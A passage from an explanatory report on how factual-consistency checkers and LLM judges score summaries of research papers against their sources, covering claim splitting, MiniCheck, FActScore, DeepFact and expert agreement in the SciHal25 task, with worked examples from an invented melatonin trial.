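A check can also fail when the evidence for a summary sentence is spread across several sentences of the paper. The sentence "Melatonin helped only the participants who kept a regular bedtime" is accurate, but it relies on two sentences in the melatonin abstract, one reporting the benefit and one reporting no difference among the other participants. A check that uses only the best-matching sentence finds partial support and gives a low score. A less careful summary that omitted the bedtime could score higher, because its wording closely matches one sentence.

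Checks work better when the program combines evidence from several sentences. In the tests that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used to choose their method, the F1 score was 0.57 when they used only the most similar sentence, 0.65 when they took the strongest score among five sentences, and 0.72 when they added up all five scores. Longer passages can also change the scores. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied AlignScore to answers drawn from several computer science papers. The average score for the same answers rose from 0.15 with single source sentences to 0.27 with two sentences added on each side, so a pass mark that suits one setting would be wrong for the other.

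The way a program divides the paper also affects its results. Zhong and Litman split papers where the argument changes direction instead of at a fixed length. With this change, the small MiniCheck scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 85% of the time on one set of arXiv papers, up from 79%. With AlignScore, the same change raised tau on LongEval from 0.37 to 0.44 but slightly lowered it on both parts of LongSciVerify.

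Lost conditions combine several of these problems. "Participants on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner" shares almost all its words with the sentence it misreports, and entailment models tend to give high scores to pairs of texts with similar wording, sometimes even when the second text is meaningless. The sentence that would expose the error begins "Among the others", and a model that reads it alone cannot tell who the others are. Few studies have directly measured how often checkers catch lost conditions, but experts often find this kind of error in summaries of trials.

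Rewording technical text produces false alarms instead. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as replacing words with synonyms, simplifying sentences or using a negation to make an equivalent statement. The scores should have stayed the same, but all six checkers they tested changed them to some degree. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it had trouble with negations. UniEval, which rates several qualities of a summary, lowered its scores for negated versions in all three subject areas. The researchers did not have people check the rewrites, so some of the score changes may have been justified.

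In plain-language summaries, false alarms like these would penalise helpful changes, such as replacing "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that LongDocFACTScore and similar scores favour summaries that copy from the source, and they recommend using other measures alongside it. A developer who chose between systems using only such scores would tend to pick the one that rewrites least.

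## Splitting a summary into claims and asking a language model to judge them

An LLM can match "wisdom teeth" to "third molars", so it should penalise helpful rewording less than a sentence-level check does. It can also process a whole paper at once and give reasons for its verdict. Many newer detectors therefore use an LLM as the judge, usually after breaking the summary into claims small enough to check one at a time.

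### The four steps

1. **Split.** An LLM rewrites each sentence of the summary as a list of short statements, each with one piece of information.
2. **Find evidence.** A program picks out the passages of the paper that bear on each claim, or supplies the whole paper.
3. **Judge.** An LLM reads the claim beside the evidence and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither.
4. **Combine.** The program turns the labels into a result for the sentence or the summary.

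Suppose a summary of the invented melatonin trial includes the sentence "In an eight-week trial of 240 adults aged 60 to 75, participants without a regular bedtime fell asleep sooner on melatonin." This sentence can be split into four claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the abstract | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted eight weeks. | "every night for eight weeks" | Supported |
| The trial enrolled 240 adults. | "240 adults" | Supported |
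| The participants were aged 60 to 75. | "aged 60 to 75" | Supported |
| Participants without a regular bedtime fell asleep sooner on melatonin. | "Among the others, we found no difference" | Contradicted |

Under a strict rule, the whole sentence fails because one claim fails. If the program instead reports the share of supported claims, the sentence scores 75%. Either way, the user can see which part is wrong.

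### Errors in the split

A careless split can make a correct sentence look false. For example, "Among participants who kept a regular bedtime, the melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner" might be split into "Some participants kept a regular bedtime" and "The melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner." The second claim omits the condition about bedtime, so a good judge will reject it even though the original sentence was correct.

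Splitting a summary into claims can also hide an error. An example is the sentence "Melatonin made no difference to participants without a regular bedtime because the trial lasted only eight weeks." The abstract supports both halves, but the summariser added the "because". If the split drops that word, the language model checks only the two supported halves, and the sentence passes.

Jung and colleagues, who scored AI agents against Cochrane reviews, added steps to prevent such losses. After the split, an LLM replaces pronouns and other vague references, then another step restores missing comparisons and conditions. The last two steps discard irrelevant and repeated claims. Using GPT-5.1 for the early steps and a smaller model for the later ones cut the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per conclusion. Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting claims and found 96.4% faithful to the original sentence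 and 96.0% complete.

Those are good results, but a small error rate per claim becomes a much larger one per summary. If 4% of claims are incomplete and the errors are independent, 56% of summaries with 20 claims will contain at least one incomplete claim. The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, again independently, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of flawless 20-claim summaries. At a rate of 1%, it would do so in 18% of them.

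### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known score of this kind. Like the clause score that Krishna and colleagues used, it is the share of statements that a chosen source supports.

Min and colleagues split biographies written by chatbots, either from memory or with a search engine, into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is the main reason to judge claims rather than whole sentences. ChatGPT scored 58%, meaning that Wikipedia supported 58% of its claims. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less.

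The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, but research papers often don't. Doctors disagree about what a review supports, a reversed result matters more than a misspelt drug name, and a discussion section may quote a study that found the opposite.

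Paying people to check one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its estimates of a system's overall score had an error of less than 2%. Verdicts on individual claims are much less reliable. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested several judges on about 3,000 of the human-labelled claims, and the best of them, GPT-4o, was right 84.3% of the time. The overall score can still be accurate because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones.

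### Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, applied the approach to summaries of research. Both worked at Elicit, which makes a search tool for academic papers. They first tested their method on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle unsupported claim. An LLM estimated the probability that each claim was correct, and the program multiplied the results:

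P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × P(claim 3) × …

A low product of the claims' probabilities marks the summary as faulty, but the product shrinks as the number of claims grows. If every claim has a probability of 0.97, the product is 0.86 for five claims and 0.54 for 20, so no single threshold suits both lengths.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the method was right 76.2% of the time, a record for the benchmark. But GPT-4 scored 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary, a difference that could be chance with 4,000 test items. Splitting clearly helped only the weaker ChatGPT, which scored 71.2% with splitting, compared with a published 61.2% for step-by-step reasoning.

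George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 searches from Elicit's users and had four models summarise the abstracts of the top eight results for each, with citations. To save money, they treated each sentence as one claim instead of splitting it. GPT-4 judged each sentence only against the abstracts it cited, and sentences without citations were ignored. They read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every "supported" one but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all the counts of unsupported claims by two thirds.

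| Summariser | Unsupported claims per summary, as flagged | Adjusted | Adjusted, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.57 | 1.24 |

These models are from 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but the errors are familiar. One summary reported that family doctors who held their own budgets had secured shorter waiting times for their patients, when the abstract stated only that the study investigated whether they had. Other summaries slightly exaggerated a finding or implied a link between two independent results.

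### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

The adjusted figures are estimates because every detector flags some sound claims and misses some unsupported ones. The share of claims it flags depends on both error rates:

share flagged = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

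Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 claims. The table shows how many are really unsupported under different assumptions.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Assumed catch rate | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 79 |
| 4% | 60% | 107 |
| 8% | 80% | 28 |

The false alarm rate matters most because sound claims far outnumber unsupported ones. In the last row, most of the 100 flagged claims are sound.

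The same arithmetic shows a problem with the two-thirds correction: the share of flags that are right depends on how often the summariser makes unsupported claims. In the first row, 63 of the 100 flags are right, close to the 66% that George and Stuhlmüller found. If the same detector checked 1,000 claims from a better summariser, only 20 of them unsupported, it would flag 55, and about 16 of those flags (29%) would be right. Using one correction for all four models therefore probably overstates the errors of the best summariser and understates those of the worst.

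A hundred verdicts is also a small sample. If half of them were "unsupported", the true figure behind the 66% could plausibly be from 52% to 78%, which would put ChatGPT's count between 0.48 and 0.72. Even with no mistakes among the 50 "supported" verdicts, up to about 6% of accepted sentences could be unsupported. In a ten-sentence summary, that could add another half an unsupported claim.

### Revising a summary with critiques

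The last column of the Factored Verification table comes from an attempt to repair the summaries. The judge wrote a short critique of each sentence, and the model that had written the summary revised it using the critiques of the rejected sentences. The estimated number of unsupported claims fell by 21% for ChatGPT and 45% for GPT-4.

Checking sentence by sentence seems to have been important. When George and Stuhlmüller asked GPT-4 to find the false claims in its whole summary and then correct them, the number of flagged claims rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The starting figure of 1.55 differs from the 1.26 in their main results, so the two experiments may not be directly comparable.

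The improvement from critiques may be smaller than it looks. The same kind of automatic check produced the critiques and scored the revisions, so a model could improve its score by rewording a sentence that the check had wrongly rejected. Since about a third of the rejections were mistaken, some revisions probably removed or weakened sound claims.

### Small trained checkers

Calling a large model for every claim is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters that does nearly as well as GPT-4 did at the time. Its developers produced the multi-sentence training examples mentioned above as follows:

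1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "120 people took melatonin", these might be "The trial enrolled 240 people" and "Half of them took melatonin."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing, and the claim usually loses its support.

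The documents that support a claim and those that don't are very similar, so the checker can't tell them apart from the wording alone. A second set of examples uses real documents with one sentence removed at a time.

MiniCheck's developers tested it on ten collections of human-labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and AlignScore 70.4%. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

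Researchers tested whether splitting helps by dividing sentences into facts, usually two to four, and rejecting a sentence if any fact failed. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, while MiniCheck's fell by 1.4. Splitting also doubled the cost of using GPT-4. The results were probably poor because each extra fact gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. Splitting still shows the user where the error is, unlike a single score for the sentence.

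A larger MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, trailed the best LLMs in later work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,749 test items from 14 collections and concluded that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers with the original labels but fifth after the corrections, when it scored 81.2 against 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved almost every LLM further. The corrections may have favoured LLMs, though, because Seo and colleagues re-examined only items on which at least one LLM had disagreed with the human label.

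Small checkers can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on an updated version of MiniCheck's benchmark, just above the larger MiniCheck's 77.4%, but they had trained it on other items from the same benchmark. On SciFact, the collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts, it scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

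That comparison needs caution because an ordinary entailment model labelled 74% of SciFact claims correctly in the November 2026 test described above, so MiniCheck's score of exactly 50% may reflect how the researchers ran it. A version of ThinknCheck trained without explanations scored 21.7%, far worse than guessing, which also suggests a technical problem. The arithmetic result may be more useful for research summaries. When a claim required a calculation from numbers in the text, both checkers were right only 51% to 52% of the time, and extra training on science and arithmetic raised ThinknCheck's figure to 61%.

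Training a checker for a specific field can help more. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that training MiniCheck on financial claims raised its F1 on similar claims from 67 to 86, and its F1 on two outside collections by 8 to 11 points. A checker trained on summaries of papers might improve as much, but someone would first have to build the training set.

### Testing judges against doctors

Jung and colleagues compared three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with various prompts and settings, on the 129 facts that doctors had labelled. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with an F1 of 0.84 averaged over the three labels. It agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

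The judge did well enough on this test to stand in for a doctor, but it would probably do slightly worse on new facts, because the researchers chose the best combination of model, prompt and settings using the same facts on which they report its score. Only 19 of the 129 facts were contradictions, so each one changes the measured catch rate for contradictions by about five percentage points. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge catches contradictions, the kind of error that matters most to patients.

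### Deliberately altered answers

Researchers can avoid the need for expert labels by introducing errors themselves. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia and had an LLM write five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one set, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776, to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781, and in the last version, the colonies free themselves from Spain.

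A good score should fall at every step as errors increase. Gharsallah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 when the score always falls. Systems that split the answer into claims reached −0.94 to −0.96, while LLMs that gave the whole answer one score ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. The fairest comparison is between the two setups that used Llama 3.3. It reached −0.86 when it judged whole answers and −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims, which an entailment model then judged.

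This is better evidence for splitting than the MiniCheck experiment provides, but for a different task. The share of supported claims is well suited to counting how many facts someone has changed, but it may have no advantage in deciding whether a single sentence is right. The alterations were also mostly to names, dates and similar details, rather than the lost conditions and overgeneralisations that experts find in summaries of trials.

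LLM judges penalize some errors more than others. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) altered news summaries in eight ways and had two small LLMs, trained as judges, rate them from 1 to 5. One of them, Themis, typically gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names or added negations, a 3 to those with wrong numbers or dates, and a 4 to those with changed tenses. The tense changes were meant as grammatical slips, so a mild penalty was reasonable. But in a summary of a trial, changing "reduced" to "reduces" can broaden the conclusion, and a judge like this would lower its rating only slightly. The ratings leave out alterations that the judges missed, since Vasava and Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating had changed.

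### Repeated runs and a model's own text

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same summary. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the news summaries that Laban and colleagues used to test SummaC.

| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy with randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
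| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling makes a judge give the same verdict each time, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps a little but takes three times as much computation. For Qwen3, the vote lowered a 21% error rate by only about one percentage point, because most of its mistakes were the same from run to run.

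A judge may also favour its own writing, as the ratings of whole summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* suggest. Splitting removes most of the style by which a model might recognise its own writing, so the bias could be weaker for single claims, but this is a guess. But splitting would not help if the judge and the summariser misread a result in the same way. Gharsallah and colleagues raise this concern without measuring it. The same problem could affect the health study, where OpenAI made both the judge and the system with the highest F1 in the clean room. Jung and colleagues could test this by scoring the same answers with their Claude and Gemini judges.

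### DeepFact and the SciFact labels

Some checkers search the web for evidence instead of relying on one paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents one for long research reports written by AI agents. This checker reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, generates follow-up questions about each one and then gives a verdict with reasons.

On 621 claims from 15 reports, it was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Four earlier programs, which divide sentences into claims and compare them with search results, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. Labeling every claim as supported would have scored about 59%. The earlier programs recognized only 37% to 58% of the supported claims as supported, partly because short search excerpts rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. The strict rule for combining verdicts would have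 made this worse.

The comparison favours the new checker because that checker helped to produce the labels. Experts with PhD-level training first judged the claims on their own, then revised their labels over three rounds after reading AI checkers' reasons. In the last two rounds, those reasons came from the same GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 checkers that Huang and colleagues later scored.

The researchers had reason to let experts revise their labels. They had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest, including 120 with planted errors. Experts working alone labeled only 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, compared with 90.9% after the three rounds.

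Huang and colleagues also ran the checker on 188 SciFact claims. It disagreed with the published label on 29, for an accuracy of 84.6%. They then examined the disagreements:

- In 12 cases, the abstract did not back up the published label.
- In 7 cases, the experts weren't confident enough to decide.
- In 4 cases, the experts sided with the checker.
- In 6 cases, the experts sided with the published label.

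From this they estimate a true accuracy of 94.7%. They count all 12 unsupported labels in the checker's favour and assume that it was also right in 40% of the 17 other cases, the rate among the ten that the experts decided. Both steps are generous, since a badly justified label can still be correct. Adding only the four cases that the experts decided for the checker to the 159 claims on which it agreed with the label gives 163 out of 188, or 87%. Nobody examined those 159 claims, and some of their labels may be wrong too.

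SciFact lists the disputed claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The abstract reports no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but for a rare mutation it reports an odds ratio of 2.26 (confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15). The checker was right to reject the claim, because it omits the restriction to common variants.

Another disagreement arose because the label records whether the paired abstract supports the claim, whereas the checker judged whether the claim is true. The abstract supports the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but the checker rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer finding is useful to a patient, but a summary of the older paper would still be faithful if it made the original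 claim.

### Cost, evidence and failures compared

The table compares these methods with the sentence-level checks. The first four costs come from the 2024 MiniCheck tests and the last from DeepFact with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 claims | What the user sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | $0.02 | A score | Rejects sound rewording |
| MiniCheck | $0.02 | A score | Does poorly on arithmetic and unfamiliar fields |
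| GPT-4, sentence by sentence | $8 | A verdict, with reasons on request | Changes its verdict between runs |
| GPT-4 after splitting | $16 | A verdict on each claim | Loses conditions and links between claims |
| DeepFact's checker | $1,160 | Reasons with evidence from the web | Rejects faithful claims that newer research disputes |

Judging claims in groups of ten cuts the cost of the DeepFact checker to about $210, but lowers its accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

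The main advantage of an LLM judge for someone reading a summary is that it gives written reasons. George and Stuhlmüller write that they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's critiques. But convincing reasons can mislead. In the DeepFact experiment, when the AI checker was right and an expert had been wrong, the expert switched to the right answer in four out of five cases. When the checker was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert switched to the wrong answer about one time in six.

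An LLM judge's verdict also depends on the passages it receives. Given the whole paper on the fimH gene, it could detect that the 98% figure belongs to "another study". If a search program passes along only the sentence most similar to the claim, the judge may mark the figure as supported, as an entailment model would. None of the studies above tested judges on misattributed results, and none used a judge released in the second half of 2026. The health study used GPT-6.1 Sol only to write some of the answers.

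## How far experts agree, and what that means for testing detectors

Researchers calculate a detector's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels from people, so the figure is only as reliable as the labels. Most test sets give only one final label per claim, so readers can't see whether the labellers disagreed. SciHal25, a 2025 competition on detecting unsupported claims in scientific answers, is an exception. Its organisers, who work at Elsevier, also published a table showing how two experts separately labelled 2,466 of the claims.

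### How the organisers built the test

Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) started with more than 50,000 questions that people had asked Elsevier's Scopus AI, as described in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. They kept 500 questions from five fields, including medicine and engineering, and had an LLM reword them to protect users' privacy. Scopus AI answered each question from up to 20 abstracts, and the organisers extracted individual claims from the answers. The published dataset has 4,592 claims from 488 questions.

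To choose the labels, they studied 136 feedback responses from users. The most common complaint was that an answer missed the main concept (34.6%), followed by factual errors and answers that were too general (21.3% each), and unrelated references (11.8%). They also analysed the tool's output themselves and drew on published lists of error types, arriving at eight labels in three groups. The table illustrates the labels with invented claims about the melatonin trial and gives each label's share of the SciHal claims.

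| Group | Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | "The trial enrolled 240 adults." | 38.7% |
| Unverifiable | Related but unverifiable | "Melatonin reduces jet lag." | 20.3% |
| Unverifiable | Unrelated and unverifiable | "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure." | 4.1% |
| Contradiction | Opposite meaning | "The melatonin group took longer to fall asleep." | 15.4% |
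| Contradiction | Misinterpretation | "Melatonin cures insomnia." | 10.8% |
| Contradiction | Entity error | "Participants took valerian or a placebo." | 5.6% |
| Contradiction | Numeric error | "The trial enrolled 420 adults." | 2.9% |
| Contradiction | Missing information | "The melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner." | 2.1% |

Users most often complain that an answer misses the point. This complaint has no label of its own, because an answer can miss the point even when every claim in it is supported.

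The experts chose a label by following a decision tree:

1. Do the abstracts contain enough to check the claim? If not, choose one of the two unverifiable labels, depending on whether the claim and the abstracts share a topic.
2. Does at least one passage directly entail the claim, with no other passage contradicting it? If so, choose entailment.
3. Does a passage directly contradict the claim? If so, choose entity error, numeric error or opposite meaning.
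4. Otherwise, treat the claim as an indirect contradiction. Choose missing information if it leaves out something critical, or misinterpretation if it overclaims, underclaims or reasons badly.

Overgeneralisations are hard to place in this tree. Take the sentence "Melatonin helps people with insomnia who keep a regular bedtime to fall asleep sooner." An expert who judges the gist could choose "entailment". Another might notice that the trial included nobody under 60 and choose "related but unverifiable". "Missing information" would fit because the sentence omits the age range, and "misinterpretation" would fit because it overclaims. These four labels cover all three broad groups, so the sentence is still hard to place when experts use only the three broad labels.

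### Altered claims

To get enough examples of every error, the organisers picked 65% of the claims at random and had an LLM introduce errors into them. The label shares in the table are therefore not Scopus AI's error rates. Li and colleagues say the unaltered claims could be used to estimate the tool's own error rate, but they don't publish an estimate. Two of the competing teams say 75% of the claims were altered, but the organisers' figure is more likely to be right.

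The alterations did not always produce the errors the organisers intended. Only 35% of the claims were unaltered, but 38.7% were labelled as supported in the final data. So at least 150 altered claims were labelled as supported, even if every unaltered claim was too. The organisers also told the LLM to balance the types of error, which would have put about 9% of the claims under each of the seven error labels, but only 2.1% were finally labelled as missing information.

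Planted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained detectors reached an F1 of 99.6% on a collection of false answers that an LLM had written on request, but only 66% to 69% on two collections of errors that models had made without being asked to. The collections differ in other ways, such as the length of the source texts, but a detector may partly learn to recognise the style of planted errors. Scores on SciHal could be too high for the same reason.

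### Cohen's kappa

One expert in the relevant field labelled each claim and wrote a short justification. The organisers kept this label if it matched the verdict of Elsevier's own LLM-based detector. If the two differed, which happened for slightly more than half of the claims, a second expert labelled the claim independently, and a third read both labels and justifications and made the final decision. All the claims in the competition's test set are ones on which the first expert and the detector disagreed.

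Each claim took about seven minutes to label, so a single pass through the whole set would take more than 500 hours. The organisers therefore used extra experts only for disputed claims. The table shows how the first two experts labelled the claims.

| First expert | Second expert: contradiction | Second expert: entailment | Second expert: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 420 | 217 | 123 | 760 |
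| Entailment | 268 | 704 | 254 | 1,226 |
| Unverifiable | 124 | 122 | 234 | 480 |
| **Total** | 812 | 1,043 | 611 | 2,466 |

They gave the same label to 420 + 704 + 234 = 1,358 claims, or 55%. Some of these matches would occur even if both experts had labelled at random, as long as each used the three labels as often as they actually did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

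To find the chance agreement, multiply the two experts' totals for each label, add the results and divide by the square of the number of claims:

chance agreement = (760 × 812 + 1,226 × 1,043 + 480 × 611) ÷ 2,466² = 0.36

kappa = (0.55 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.30

The experts' agreement was therefore about 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which Li and colleagues call "fair". With all eight labels, they agreed on 44% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.23.

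Percentage agreement and kappa can differ greatly. Suppose two checkers each reject five of 100 claims, and three of the rejected claims are the same. They agree on 96 claims, but because both accept nearly everything, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.58.

Agreement on the whole SciHal set would be higher than 55%, because the organisers sought a second opinion only where a model had disagreed with the first expert, and the first expert is most likely to have made a mistake on those claims. If a second expert had confirmed every label the model agreed with, overall agreement would be about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, since an expert and a model can agree on a wrong label.

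The experts disagreed mainly about whether the abstracts supported a claim, not about whether an unsupported claim contradicted the abstracts or only went beyond them. For 861 claims, about a third, one expert thought the abstracts supported the claim and the other didn't. Merging the two kinds of unsupported claim into one category raises agreement to 65%, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance to 50%, so kappa stays at 0.30.

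Agreement also varied between the eight labels. The first expert chose "missing information" for 105 claims and the second for 79, but they agreed on only four. Random labelling would have produced about three matches. They agreed more often on numeric errors, where the first expert found 27, the second found 45, and 18 of these were the same.

### How the detectors did

Eleven teams entered the three-label task and seven entered the eight-label task. The organisers ranked them by weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how often the label occurs. A program that called every claim supported would score about 0.22 on the three-label task if the labels occurred in the same proportions as in the whole set.

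Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, describe the system that won the three-label task. They fine-tuned entailment models on SciHal claims and combined the votes of three of them. One model scored 0.57 when they trained it on disputed claims but 0.50 when they trained it on undisputed ones. DeepSeek-R1, which they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.49, and its score fell to 0.44 when they told it to split each claim into parts before judging it. After a split, one unsupported detail was enough for the model to reject a claim that the experts had accepted for its overall meaning.

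In *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*, Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) had Llama 3.1 write a justification and a label for each claim, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model at the last token it wrote. In *A.M.P at SciHal2025*, Le and Dang (2025) used only prompts. They had a model choose among the eight labels and converted its choice to one of the three. On the training claims, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.58 to 0.69, but it improved three other models' scores by at most 0.01.

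Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, fine-tuned a single entailment model. Carla and Uban (2025), in *SciBERT Meets Contrastive Learning*, further trained SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, to represent each claim and the abstracts that support it in similar ways.

| Team | Main method | Three labels | Eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and colleagues | Fine-tuned entailment models | 0.62 | 0.47 |
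| Cao and colleagues | Classifier on an LLM's internal numbers | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Galimzianova and colleagues | One fine-tuned entailment model | 0.59 | Did not enter |
| Le and Dang | Prompted LLM | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Carla and Uban | SciBERT | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The test set has 500 claims, so each score could easily be off by about four points in either direction, and the ranking of these teams means little. The results are also dated, since none of the models is from 2026. Published SciHal results for the strongest current LLMs are hard to find.

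### Comparing the detectors with the experts

The best detector's 0.62 and the experts' 55% measure different things, partly because they use different formulas. That part is easy to fix by treating the second expert's labels as correct and scoring the first expert against them. The first expert's weighted F1 is then 0.54 on three labels and 0.43 on eight, still below the best detectors' scores.

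The larger problem is that the organisers scored the detectors against the final label, whereas the expert figures measure agreement between two people who worked separately. If the third expert always chose one of the two existing labels, the first two experts would match the final label 78% of the time on average. That would put them well ahead of the detectors, but only because the final label came from one of them. A fair comparison would need another expert who had no part in setting the labels.

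The choice of test claims also affects the scores. For each test claim, an LLM's label had differed from the first expert's, so a detector that gives the same label as the LLM is wrong whenever the final label matches the first expert's. Cao and colleagues' trained classifier was right on 87% of the undisputed claims they held back for testing but on only 62% of the disputed ones. Galimzianova and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 0.75 on held-back training claims, which included both kinds, but 0.58 on the competition's public leaderboard.

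Another flaw favours the trained detectors. The organisers split the set by claim rather than by question, so every question in the test set also appears in the training set. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5% of the test claims closely resembled a training claim, but they accept that familiar questions and answers may still have helped the detectors.

Even so, the scores suggest that detectors and experts struggle with some of the same labels. The table gives the F1 for each label. The Llama figures are for disputed training claims, and the Gemini figures are for all training claims, including the easier ones.

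| Label | Two experts | Llama 3, prompted by Cao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted by Le and Dang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Numeric error | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Related but unverifiable | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Misinterpretation | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Entity error | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated and unverifiable | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
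| Missing information | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The "missing information" label marks claims that leave out a condition given in the paper. The experts didn't agree on which claims did this, so we can't tell from the table whether the models are bad at finding them.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a detector gave every disputed claim the same label as the first expert did. Its accuracy would be 100% against the first expert's labels and 55% against the second's. Each figure measures how often the detector agrees with one expert about what counts as support, not its accuracy in any absolute sense. Anyone who publishes a single figure has therefore chosen a standard, even if they don't say so.

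*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the standard can matter. People labelled 900 answers to general knowledge questions as factually correct or not. LLM judges then labelled the same answers, using one of two main prompts. One told the judge to check whether the reference answer supported everything in the response, and the other told it to accept correct additions.

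On 300 answers written by Llama 3, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.31 with the first prompt and 0.78 with the second. With the first prompt, it rejected 110 answers that the human labellers had accepted and accepted one that they had rejected. It was mostly applying a stricter standard than theirs, so the 0.31 alone could make it look like a poor judge. The prompt made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.7, whose kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.76, so models differ in how they interpret the same instruction. For summaries of papers, the stricter first prompt may well be the better one, as Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge.

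The labels in one dataset can also reflect different standards. Schopf and colleagues found nearly identical SciHal claims with different labels. When a claim included information missing from the abstracts, the experts sometimes called it a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable, with almost the same justifications. Some experts accepted a claim that could be inferred from an abstract, while others required the abstract to state it outright.

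An LLM that consistently applies the written definitions loses points on such labels, but a fine-tuned model can learn the experts' habits from the training claims. The fine-tuned models' success in this competition is therefore weak evidence that they are better at recognising unsupported claims in general.

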